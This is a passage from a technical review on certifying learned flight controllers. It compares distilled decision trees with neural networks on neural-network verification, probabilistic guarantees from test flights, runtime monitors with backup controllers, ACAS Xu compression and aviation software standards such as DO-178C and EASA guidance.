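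The figures measure how permissive the check was, not whether the accepted actions were safe. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say the learned bounds captured the disturbances well enough, but do not count how often a disturbance exceeded those bounds. Their software runs 50 times a second, so a Gaussian disturbance would fall outside a perfectly predicted three-sigma range about once every seven seconds. They also note that the method doesn't handle sudden events such as a person pushing the drone.

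The published formula for the return condition also doesn't match its definition. The definition requires the drone to be able to return under every permitted disturbance, but the formula accepts a state if the drone could return under at least one. The strict condition could not work as described, because the target is practically a single point and no controller can hit an exact point under every disturbance. A larger target region would solve this.

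A learned W also complicates verification of a surrogate tree, because engineers normally finish the proof before take-off and the estimate of W can change in flight. One solution is to prove results for several possible values of W in advance, like the climb-rate tree's bands, and have the software look up the result for the current estimate. The software would also need a safe response if the estimate rose while the drone was already close to an obstacle.

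### Guarantees from sampled flights

If gusts have no upper limit, engineers can aim for a high probability of success instead of certainty. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that designs a controller from recorded disturbances and certifies it with the same data. The method starts with a controller designed from very few recordings and tests it on all the others. If the controller fails on any of them, the method adds one of the failures to the training set and designs a new controller. It stops when the controller succeeds on every recording outside the training set. The fewer recordings it used for training, the higher the success probability it can certify.

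The test used a simulated drone with six state variables. The drone had to reach a goal region within 64 steps and avoid unsafe areas, in gusts from a Dryden model. With 50 recorded disturbance sequences, the method certified a success probability above 64% on average over 100 repetitions. An established method, which first builds a set of models that very probably contains the true one, certified 38% from the same amount of data. Both certificates have a confidence of 99.2%, so each has at most a 0.8% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky set of recordings.

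Even 64% is far too low for an aircraft, but 50 recordings are few, and the method had to use them for both design and certification. Engineers who already have a finished tree can use the simpler test-set method, which Paccagnan and colleagues also describe. If the tree succeeds in all of n new test flights, its failure probability is at most ε, where

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.008

at the same confidence. For n = 50, this certifies a success probability of 90.8%. A certificate of 99.9% would need about 4,800 flights without a failure.

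The same formula can turn a proof with a hard bound into a statement about random gusts. The proof establishes that a flight can violate the property only if a disturbance leaves W, so

P(violation in a flight) ≤ P(some disturbance in the flight leaves W)

Engineers fix the disturbance set W, prove the tree safe for it, and then record new flights. If no disturbance leaves W in 480 flights, they can say with 99.2% confidence that at most 1% of similar flights will violate the property. Because this calculation counts whole flights, gusts within a flight can depend on one another. Unlike direct tests of one tree, the same wind records can support proofs about several trees, provided W covers gusts and not errors that depend on the controller.

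All these guarantees assume that recorded and future flights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Fifty flights on one afternoon share the same weather, so they contain less information than fifty independent flights would. The guarantees also don't apply to a new airframe, a different season or an ageing battery.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can check the bound during flight. The software calculates the residual at every step and switches to a backup controller if the residual falls outside W. Tiwari suggests also monitoring the functions that prove stability, such as V above, but did not test this. If V rises in a state where the proof requires it to fall, either an assumption or the software is wrong.

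A monitor can only detect a gust after it has moved the aircraft. Suppose a steady gust of 3 hits the climb-rate drone while it is climbing at 0.2. One period later, the drone is climbing at 0.5. The tree's command of −2 is too weak to counter the gust, but a backup that can command −4 reduces the climb rate by 0.1 per period and returns it to the band in three periods. The backup therefore needs its own proof, which must cover states well outside the tree's band and a larger W. The drone also needs enough free space to climb briefly at 0.5.

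Sensor error makes detection harder. The monitor calculates the gust from two climb-rate readings taken a tenth of a second apart. If each reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the calculated gust can be wrong by 1 metre per second squared, twice the limit being checked. To avoid false alarms, the monitor would have to ignore calculated gusts of up to 1.5 metres per second squared. It could then miss a real gust of 2.5, which is more than the tree can handle. Averaging over several periods reduces the error but delays the handover.

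The Crazyflie experiments do include a working handover, but a different condition triggers it. The backup takes over when the predicted states touch a wall or the return condition fails. The method does not check whether the last disturbance stayed within its predicted range, so the network stays in control if the prediction is too optimistic. The backup is a linear controller designed for a model without disturbances, and the researchers do not prove that it is safe in the passage.

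After a fault, the backup may also depend on the part that failed. Bernini and colleagues explain that a quadcopter with one weak motor can keep some control by limiting the other three to match, if the fault is mild and the manoeuvres are gentle. A backup that relies on full thrust would worsen the loss of control, so engineers need to prove it safe in a model that includes the weakened motor.

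## Verifying the network directly instead

The main objection to surrogate trees is that engineers may not need them. If a tool can prove a property of the teacher network itself, engineers don't have to show that the network behaves like a tree, and the aircraft keeps its best controller. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) add in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that policies extracted from networks may work less well and take more storage. How strong the objection is depends on what network verifiers can now prove about flight and how much worse the trees are.

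### Bounds and branches

Most current verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, layer by layer. If the limits satisfy the property, the proof is finished. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each one, a method called branch and bound.

Take a small network for the climb-rate drone, with two ReLU units a and b:

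a = max(0, 10v),  b = max(0, 10v − 2),  u = b − a

For climb rates v between 0 and 0.4, we want to prove that the command u is never above 0 and never below −2.

- With plain intervals, a lies between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 2, so u lies between −4 and 2. This proves neither limit.
- With linear bounds, a equals 10v, and b lies between 0 and 5v (the line that joins its two end values). So u lies between −10v and −5v. This proves the upper limit, but u could still be as low as −4.
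- Branching on b proves the lower limit. If b is off, v is at most 0.2 and u = −10v, which is at least −2. If b is on, u is exactly −2.

Every split can double the number of cases, so good tools tighten their bounds before splitting. Here, the lower line b ≥ 10v − 2 would have given u ≥ −2 without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for such lines by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

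For the closed loop, a reachability program computes new bounds in every control period and substitutes them into the dynamics. Linear bounds help because they describe how the command depends on the state. With v′ = v + 0.1u and no wind, using only the range of u, from −2 to 0, gives a next climb rate between −0.2 and 0.4. Substituting the linear bounds gives 0 to 0.2, which is the exact range. The program repeats the process from the new set, and any surplus states accumulate, as they do for a tree.

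α,β-CROWN came first among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues ranked in the 2026 network verification competition, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one costs 150, so one mistake cancels fifteen successes. The competition covers only single decisions of a network, such as the taxiing margins, and includes no aircraft dynamics. Its new file format can express properties that relate one input to another or compare two outputs of the same network, and flight problems need both.

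### Results on flight problems

Tools for verifying closed loops have a separate competition, ARCH-COMP. In the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), Sasaki et al. caution that the benchmarks were chosen as a compromise and may favour some tools. The tools have improved quickly, and the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) alone records speed-ups of up to ten times.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new verifier, CLIPPER, on the 12 tasks of the 2025 competition. Two of the largest tasks involve flight: Airplane, with 12 state variables, and Attitude Control, with six. CLIPPER solved both. Another tool, immrax, also solved them but took four to six times as long, while CORA, an established reachability tool, reached no conclusion on either. For comparison, Schilling and colleagues verified a tree on a quadrotor model with six variables.

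However, the tests replace each system's continuous motion with straight steps (next state = present state + time step × rate of change). A result for this simplified model may not hold for the original system, because it does not cover the motion between steps or the error in each step. CORA's failure here therefore does not show how it would perform on the original continuous task.

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) used the competition's quadrotor benchmark as a template. They studied a simulated drone a few centimetres across that is modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. They trained a network with only 11 hidden units to copy a conventional controller that follows a straight, descending line.

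They first checked the network without the dynamics. One rule required it to pitch the drone down whenever the drone was more than a given distance above the line. This rule held only for distances of at least 46 units with the ordinarily trained network, and at least 30 with a network trained on deliberately perturbed inputs. The opposite rule, for a drone below the line, held only from 42 units with either network. The horizontal positions in the training data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42, so these guarantees begin too far from the line to be useful.

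In closed loop, CORA proved that the network trained on perturbed inputs brings the drone within two units of the line after 20 seconds. The proof covers starting heights from 1.43 to 4.29 but requires exact starting values for the other five state variables. When Kessler and colleagues let several variables vary at once, the computed sets grew until the program crashed. Some runs took over eight hours, even though the researchers had simplified the equations and left out turbulence. Because the network was so small, the difficulty lay mainly in the aerodynamics, which a surrogate tree would not have simplified.

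Mandal and colleagues' "aerospace controller" steers one simulated spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. Their first network, with two layers of 256 units, took a long time to check and failed in many regions. In one counterexample, the craft started less than a metre from its target and flew away before turning back. They changed the reward, cut each layer to 20 units and trained again.

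They then proved that from every state in a region 50 metres across, either the distance or the speed falls by a fixed amount within 12 steps. This took 71 separate checks and just under four hours of computing time in total. It follows that the craft eventually starts moving towards its target. Showing that it arrives would need a second proof, which they left for later. Several methods based on reachable sets failed on the same task.

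A companion study by the same group obtained the full guarantee by training a second network, V, alongside the controller. V has to be at most β in every starting state, at least α in every unsafe state (with α greater than β), and never below γ. As long as V is at most β and the craft has not arrived, each step must also lower it:

V(next state) ≤ V(present state) − ε

V then never reaches α, so the craft stays safe, and it must arrive within (β − γ)/ε steps. The verifier only has to check single steps instead of following sets of states through a long flight. If a check fails, the researchers add the counterexample to the training data and retrain both networks.

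According to Kessler and colleagues, no tool could verify the spacecraft-docking benchmark in the 2024 closed-loop competition. In 2026, Kresse and colleagues certified three docking controllers, but these were lookup-table circuits they had trained themselves, and the proofs succeeded only after repairs.

### Trees against networks in collision avoidance

The evidence that trees perform worse comes from *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). They wanted to compress the ACAS Xu table, which scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side) in each of 120 million states. Older avionics have room for about 120 megabytes, a small fraction of what the table needs.

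They fitted ordinary decision trees of different depths directly to the table, storing the average scores in each leaf. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, with a typical score error above 3.0. A 2.4-megabyte network differed from the table in 2.02% of states, with an error of 0.923.

Julian and colleagues then tested the network in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. They suggest that the network did better because it varies smoothly between the table's grid points. But the network took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 small networks. The first set was less safe than an updated table. After two changes to the training, the small networks had a slightly lower collision probability than the table but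 reversed their advice more often.

The study reports no simulated encounters for the trees. Katz and colleagues cite it as showing that networks performed better than trees, but it compared the two by how closely they matched the table. A closer match does not necessarily mean better performance, because in the simulations the network departed from the table and avoided more collisions than the table did.

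The training also favoured the network. Its loss function penalised errors more heavily if they could change the preferred advisory, which raised agreement on turns from 72–74% to 90–94%, but the trees were trained without this weighting. A fortyfold difference in storage is probably too large for the loss function to explain, but the study does not show how a tree distilled with VIPER, which weights critical states, would compare.

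A branching structure can also be compact. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) stores the advisories in diagrams that resemble decision trees but keep only one copy of identical branches. Each diagram reproduces its part of the logic exactly and takes 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, or about 12 megabytes for all five. That is larger than the networks but well within the avionics limit. However, the diagrams leave out the scores, so they cannot combine advice about several intruders. They are also too large for a person to read. The diagram used when the previous advisory was a strong right turn has 483,638 nodes.

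Boniol and colleagues compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the states where the tables give no alert, but in only 57–70% of those where they specify a turn. Some of this disagreement may come from a different version of the tables, since each of the five that Boniol and colleagues used has nearly 90 million states, whereas Julian and colleagues describe 120 million in total.

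They also checked the tables against ten properties proposed for the networks in the *Reluplex* study. Four of the properties failed on at least one table, although Reluplex had verified properties from this list on some of the networks. The network is itself a surrogate here, so a proof about it is not a proof about the table it imitates.

### A collision probability for the network

Katz and colleagues went beyond single advisories and bounded the probability of a near mid-air collision, which they define as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They used publicly available networks that advise climbs and descents and are loosely based on the ACAS X family. There is one network for each of nine previous advisories, with five layers of 25 units. The method has three parts:

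1. A network verifier lists every advisory that the network could give within a box of states. If there are several, the program splits the box, down to a minimum size.
2. The program calculates the collision probability for each box, assuming the worst advisory on its list and the worst box that each outcome could lead to.
3. It splits boxes further where these worst-case choices make a large difference, and recalculates.

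In symbols, with pᵢ the probability of outcome i,

P(box) = max over listed advisories of the sum over i of pᵢ × (largest P among the boxes that outcome i can reach)

All these approximations raise the probability, so the result is an upper bound for the network in the assumed model. The swarm study's tree model provides no such bound. The first part also builds something close to a surrogate tree, but each leaf lists every advisory the network might give in that box, so the tree includes all of the network's possible behaviour instead of approximating it.

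The model advances one second at a time. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards at an eighth of gravity, accelerate downwards at the same rate or hold its vertical speed. The protected aircraft responds a second late, and after an alert it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

The collision probability is below 6.05% from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the worst case, the aircraft is descending almost straight towards an intruder about 660 feet below. If both are flying level at that point, the probability is below 4.73%. These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower figure of roughly 1 in 10,000 from Julian and colleagues, because they cover the worst starting states instead of an average over encounters, and they concern a different system.

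The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The initial check of the networks took only 11 minutes on one processor. Some later splits required further checks, but most of the computation was probably spent following the aircraft through the boxes. With a tree, the initial check would have taken almost no time, but most of the remaining computation would still have been needed.

### What trees still offer

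A tree's advantage is clearest when the controller itself makes verification difficult. After the verifier splits a box at the tree's thresholds, each piece has one known command, whereas bounds on a network usually leave a range of commands. If there are few actions, a large set may need only a few pieces. However, having few actions cannot explain the tree's faster proof in the Verisig quadrotor comparison, because both controllers had the same actions.

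Counterexamples are useful for both kinds of controller. The docking counterexample was easy to understand as a flight path and led to a better reward. But the path did not show which of the network's weights were responsible, so the researchers had to retrain the whole network. With a small tree, an engineer can trace the bad action to a leaf and edit that leaf, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong.

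Kresse and colleagues show that such local repair is possible without a tree. Their controllers are circuits of small lookup tables, trained by gradient descent, that output the same action throughout each box-shaped cell of the state space. Their method, ReachECO, starts from a failed reachability proof and looks for other actions that would keep the system safe. As with VESPA, the action to change often comes well before the violation. A drone that climbs at 2 metres per second and can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared needs a metre to stop, so half a metre below a ceiling no command can prevent a collision. ReachECO therefore moves back one control period at a time until it finds a point from which the system can stay safe.

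Repairs for different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one set of actions that meets every requirement and stays close to the original controller. The program then repeats the proof from the earliest affected step, including the motion between control instants. Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller the program certifies is safe in the model and that, for a finite set of cells and actions, the procedure always ends, although it can end without a repair.

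They tested it on a simulated car that must not hit the car in front, and compared it with other repair methods. Some methods were given the full set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and others only the definition of a crash.

| Repair method | Information supplied | Proved safe | Time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO on circuits | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
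| Retraining circuits | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining ReLU networks | Unavoidable crashes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| Local patch on a ReLU network | Unavoidable crashes | No | 88 s, repair only | 1.2% |
| ReachECO on circuits | Crash definition | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining ReLU networks | Crash definition | No | 47 s, repair only | 41.4% |

The local patch changed the least, but the verifier could not handle the patched network, so its safety remained unproved. The ReLU network was also safer to begin with and needed less repair. The comparison is fairest within the circuits, where ReachECO changed far fewer actions than retraining.

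The repairs also raised the circuits' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, whereas VESPA's retraining lowered the scores of its cart-and-pole trees. In a second task, the controller for a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but its safety proof failed after three steps. Changing 39 cells in 42 seconds was enough to certify it. For one of the docking controllers, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. None of the three tasks involves an aircraft, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

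These results weaken both the case for distillation and the case against it. Exact cells and local repairs make a controller easier to certify, but engineers can train a controller that has them from the start.

None of these studies compares a teacher network and its distilled tree on equal terms in flight. The quadrotor proofs used different tools and computers. Julian and colleagues compared storage and accuracy but verified neither controller, and ReachECO's baselines include networks that started out safer than its circuits. A fair test would use the same aircraft model, starting states, disturbances and hardware for both controllers, and measure how well each one flies and how long its proof takes. Airplane and Attitude Control would be good candidates because network verifiers can already solve simplified versions of them.

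## Human review, flight tests and aviation rules

Two reasons to prefer a tree to a network are that proofs are faster and that people can read it. An engineer or an aviation authority reading the tree might notice a mistake that nobody had thought to specify as a property. How much they can learn from the tree depends on its size and on what they want to know.

### One path and the whole tree

An engineer can explain a single command by following one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. In the swarm study's trees of depth 15, that takes at most 15 comparisons. But each of those trees has about 1,800 leaves. Reading them all at one minute per leaf would take about 30 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how they fit together.

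Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) distinguish two meanings of "interpretable" in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*. A model is explainable if a person can understand why it made a decision, and predictable if a person can consistently tell what it will do. A path through a tree explains one decision, but a person can't predict a whole flight from it, because each command changes the state and may lead to a different leaf. Even the height-holding tree with only two leaves oscillates endlessly in a way we can see only by following it for several control periods.

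Mern and colleagues therefore build a different kind of tree. Their program simulates the policy many times from the current state and groups the runs by the actions taken. Each node shows an action, the probability of reaching it and the expected reward. A person who has to approve a plan then sees the likely next moves instead of a rule for every possible state. The software can also restrict the policy to actions in the tree, which guarantees that the sequence of actions follows one of the branches, but not that the resulting states are safe. They tested the method on a grid world, vaccine distribution and cyber security, not on flight. It would suit a route planner better than a motor controller, which can issue 500 commands a second, too many for a person to review.

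*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes that researchers often consider decision trees the most interpretable kind of model. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) add that an interpretable policy must be compact enough for a person to read and simulate. They shorten extracted trees by trying a simplification, running the policy again and keeping the change only if a statistical test shows that performance has not dropped by more than an accepted margin. For a flight controller, engineers would also have to repeat the safety proof, since average performance can hide rare failures.

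If the network flies the aircraft, a path through the tree may not explain what the network did. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) bases its explanations of another policy's behaviour on a tree distilled with DAgger. But a tree might test altitude where the network responds to climb rate. As long as the two quantities rise and fall together, the tree's actions match the network's and the explanation looks right, even though the cause it gives is wrong.

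### Readable trees for aircraft handling

The closest evidence from aviation is in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023). Its trees are reward models, not controllers. Each leaf holds a score for how well a simulated fast jet is flying. A separate program flies the jet by predicting its motion with five neural networks and searching for the commands with the highest predicted score.

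To build a reward tree, an evaluator looks at pairs of simulated flights and picks the better one. An algorithm then grows a tree whose scores reproduce these choices. The evaluator is meant to be a human pilot, but in the experiments the researchers used a formula they had written to judge up to 1,000 pairs drawn from 200 flights. The finished trees had about 20 leaves.

In one task, the jet had to chase another at a distance of 20 units without dropping below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues read through their best tree for this task, which had 17 leaves, and compared it with the formula:

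- The tree had learned the altitude limit correctly and gave a low score below 50.
- It had not learned the ideal distance. The smallest distance in any of its tests was 43.3.
- One leaf gave too high a score to a jet more than 73 units away. The researchers traced this leaf to a single moment in one otherwise good flight.

Tracing a fault this precisely would be very hard in a network. However, the researchers recognised the missing distance because they had written the correct formula themselves. A reviewer of a tree learned from real pilots would have no such formula to compare it with. Even with the correct altitude rule, the jet still went below the limit in 8 of 500 flights. The study did not test whether pilots or engineers could understand the trees.

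The trees reduced performance somewhat. Bewley and colleagues measured the loss as a share of the gap between flying with the true formula and flying at random. The median loss on the three tasks was 12%, 4% and 5% with trees, and 0%, −3% and 1% with neural reward models. A negative loss means the jet flew better than with the true formula.

### What flight tests have shown

There appears to be no published flight of a distilled tree on a real aircraft of any size, but neural controllers have flown on small drones for years. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a network trained in simulation flew a real drone to waypoints and steadied it after a person threw it into the air. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues ran a network inside PX4, an open-source autopilot. The network replaced the whole chain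 of conventional controllers and tracked positions about as well in real flight as in simulation. *RAPTOR* (2025) reports indoor and outdoor tests of a single network on ten different quadrotors.

Success rates are lower in harder tasks. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a drone had to fly to the viewpoint of a given photograph. It succeeded in 21 of 25 indoor flights (84%), although about 30% of the video frames never arrived. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 64% to 95%.

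The conditions of a test also limit what it can show. The network in that study ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card and sent its commands by radio. The Crazyflie that Hadjiloizou and colleagues flew between closing walls got its position from a motion-capture system in the room. Neither flight tested the equipment a drone would need to fly on its own outdoors.

The main tests on a large aircraft took place in the NASA and Boeing F-15B programme. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes the programme's second phase, in which a network that kept learning during flight assisted a conventional controller. With simulated structural damage, the network generally improved pitch control significantly. With control-surface faults, the results were mixed, and the pilot's corrections sometimes tended to keep the aircraft rolling from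 side to side. A revised design performed much better in 2009. The programme still left serious concerns about complexity and unpredictable behaviour, particularly for crewed aircraft. A tree or network that stays fixed after training avoids one source of unpredictability, because its rule cannot change in flight.

Even a test flight with no errors visits only a small fraction of the possible states. A drone that acts 50 times a second chooses 30,000 actions in ten minutes. Dividing each variable of a six-variable quadrotor model into only ten intervals gives a million cells, so the flight can visit at most 3% of them. In practice it will visit far fewer, because consecutive states are close together.

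More flights give a better estimate of the failure rate, but engineers cannot fly enough hours to confirm the low rates that airliners need. Under certification guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Under aviation standards, software is therefore judged largely by how engineers specified, built and checked it.

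### What software standards ask for

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. DO-178C asks for evidence that the software does what its requirements specify and contains no unintended functions. The demands grow with the harm that a failure could cause, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (catastrophic). They include:

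- requirements at several levels of detail, with links that let a reviewer trace each one to the code and back
- tests based on those requirements, and a measurement of how much of the code the tests exercise
- evidence that the compiled program works on the flight computer, within its limits on time and memory
- qualification of software tools, meaning evidence that a tool is reliable enough for engineers to use its output without checking it

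A supplement, DO-333, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it could be false, and engineers must justify every assumption. To replace code coverage measurement with proofs, they must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They still have to run some tests on the flight computer.

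The proof that the climb-rate drone stays within ±0.25 could therefore count as evidence for one requirement. Engineers would still have to explain why ±0.25 is the right limit and show that the formula they gave the solver expresses that limit.

### Where a tree makes certification easier

If a programmer writes the tree as nested if-statements, each testing one variable, inputs that reach every leaf will exercise both outcomes of every test. The 177-node quadrotor tree has 89 leaves, so 89 well-chosen inputs give full branch coverage. They also satisfy the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, which requires tests to show that each condition independently affects its decision, because each decision here has only one condition.

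A network's code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions. A few inputs can run all of it, so full code coverage reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Coverage reveals more about a tree, unless the programmer stores the thresholds in a table and writes a short loop to read them. A few inputs then cover the loop, and the table needs a separate check.

Tests that cover every leaf of a tree can still miss a wrong threshold. If someone types 0.29 instead of 0.2 as the upper threshold of the climb-rate tree, tests at −0.3, 0 and 0.3 still reach all three leaves and give the right commands. But a drone climbing at 0.25 gets no correction, and a gust of 0.5 takes it to 0.30, outside the proved band. Tests close to each threshold would find the error, as would a proof about the code itself.

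A tree also needs fewer special tools. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes how researchers put a trained network on a drone. They freeze the network in the machine-learning program TensorFlow, turn it into machine code with a special compiler, link it to a modified version of the Betaflight flight software and compile everything again. The network is small and fast enough for this, taking up 12 kilobytes and running about 730 times a second on a small processor. But for certification, engineers would have to qualify the special compiler or verify its output. A tree written as ordinary code can go through the same compiler as the rest of the flight software.

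The software that trains and distils the tree may not need qualification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes the general view that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. The need for qualification then shifts to the verifier, because if a solver's answer replaces tests, a fault in the solver could hide a fault in the controller. A small program that rechecks the solver's proof would be much easier to qualify than the solver.

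Traceability improves only partly. A reviewer can see that the tree commands a descent above 0.2, but in a distilled tree that threshold was chosen because it separated the recorded actions well, and was not derived from a requirement. Engineers could treat every leaf as a detailed requirement and prove that the leaves together satisfy the higher-level ones. They would still have to justify any leaf that serves no stated purpose, such as one that comes from a single odd moment in the training data, or edit it by hand, as was done with the Pong tree.

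### What stays the same

A tree doesn't make the aircraft model more accurate. EASA expects evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain (the conditions its developers designed it for) and asks whether that evidence covers abnormal and extreme cases. Engineers would have to write the climb-rate proof's gust limit into that domain as a wind speed that operators can check in a forecast. EASA also asks how operators will detect worsening performance after deployment, and the monitors described earlier could help them do so.

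Sensor errors also remain a problem, as do omissions in the reward used to train the teacher. If that reward left out something important, a faithful tree will leave it out too, and a proof will not reveal the omission unless someone has stated the missing requirement. Reward trees could help because a reviewer can read what the controller is supposed to achieve before training starts.

Engineers also need to connect all this evidence in one argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a step-by-step framework for building such arguments, but its worked example uses a wheeled vehicle rather than an aircraft.

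### Where the rules stand

Regulators are still drafting rules for learned aviation software, and those for reinforcement learning are among the least settled. EASA sorts AI systems into levels from 0, where AI only processes information in the background, to 3, where it operates with little or no human intervention. A learned flight controller acts automatically, so it would probably belong to level 2 if people supervise it and level 3 if they don't.

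EASA's current guidance for machine learning, Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, dates from March 2024 and covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3. The consultation closed on 12 August. The guidance builds on a W-shaped development process that EASA developed with the company Daedalean. This process adds separate checks of the data, the training and the finished model to the usual sequence of requirements, design and testing.

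Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's summary of its recent work, prepared for a September 2026 conference, does not mention a second proposal.

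The industry standard meant to fill the gap in DO-178C is also late. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the FAA that month, gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a target of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard is due in June 2027.

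The same page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for the controllers discussed here. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, and so does a tree. The difficulty is predicting their output for inputs that nobody has tested.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan and does not set approval rules. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes during operation, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. A surrogate tree or a fixed network is learned AI, while the network on the F-15B was still learning during operation.

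According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. EASA is less strict. It asks only for a level of explanation that fits the safety risk and the operation, which leaves room for a network supported by strong evidence. A distilled tree would probably also fall under the new rules because it is derived from training data, even if its flight code is a list of if-statements.
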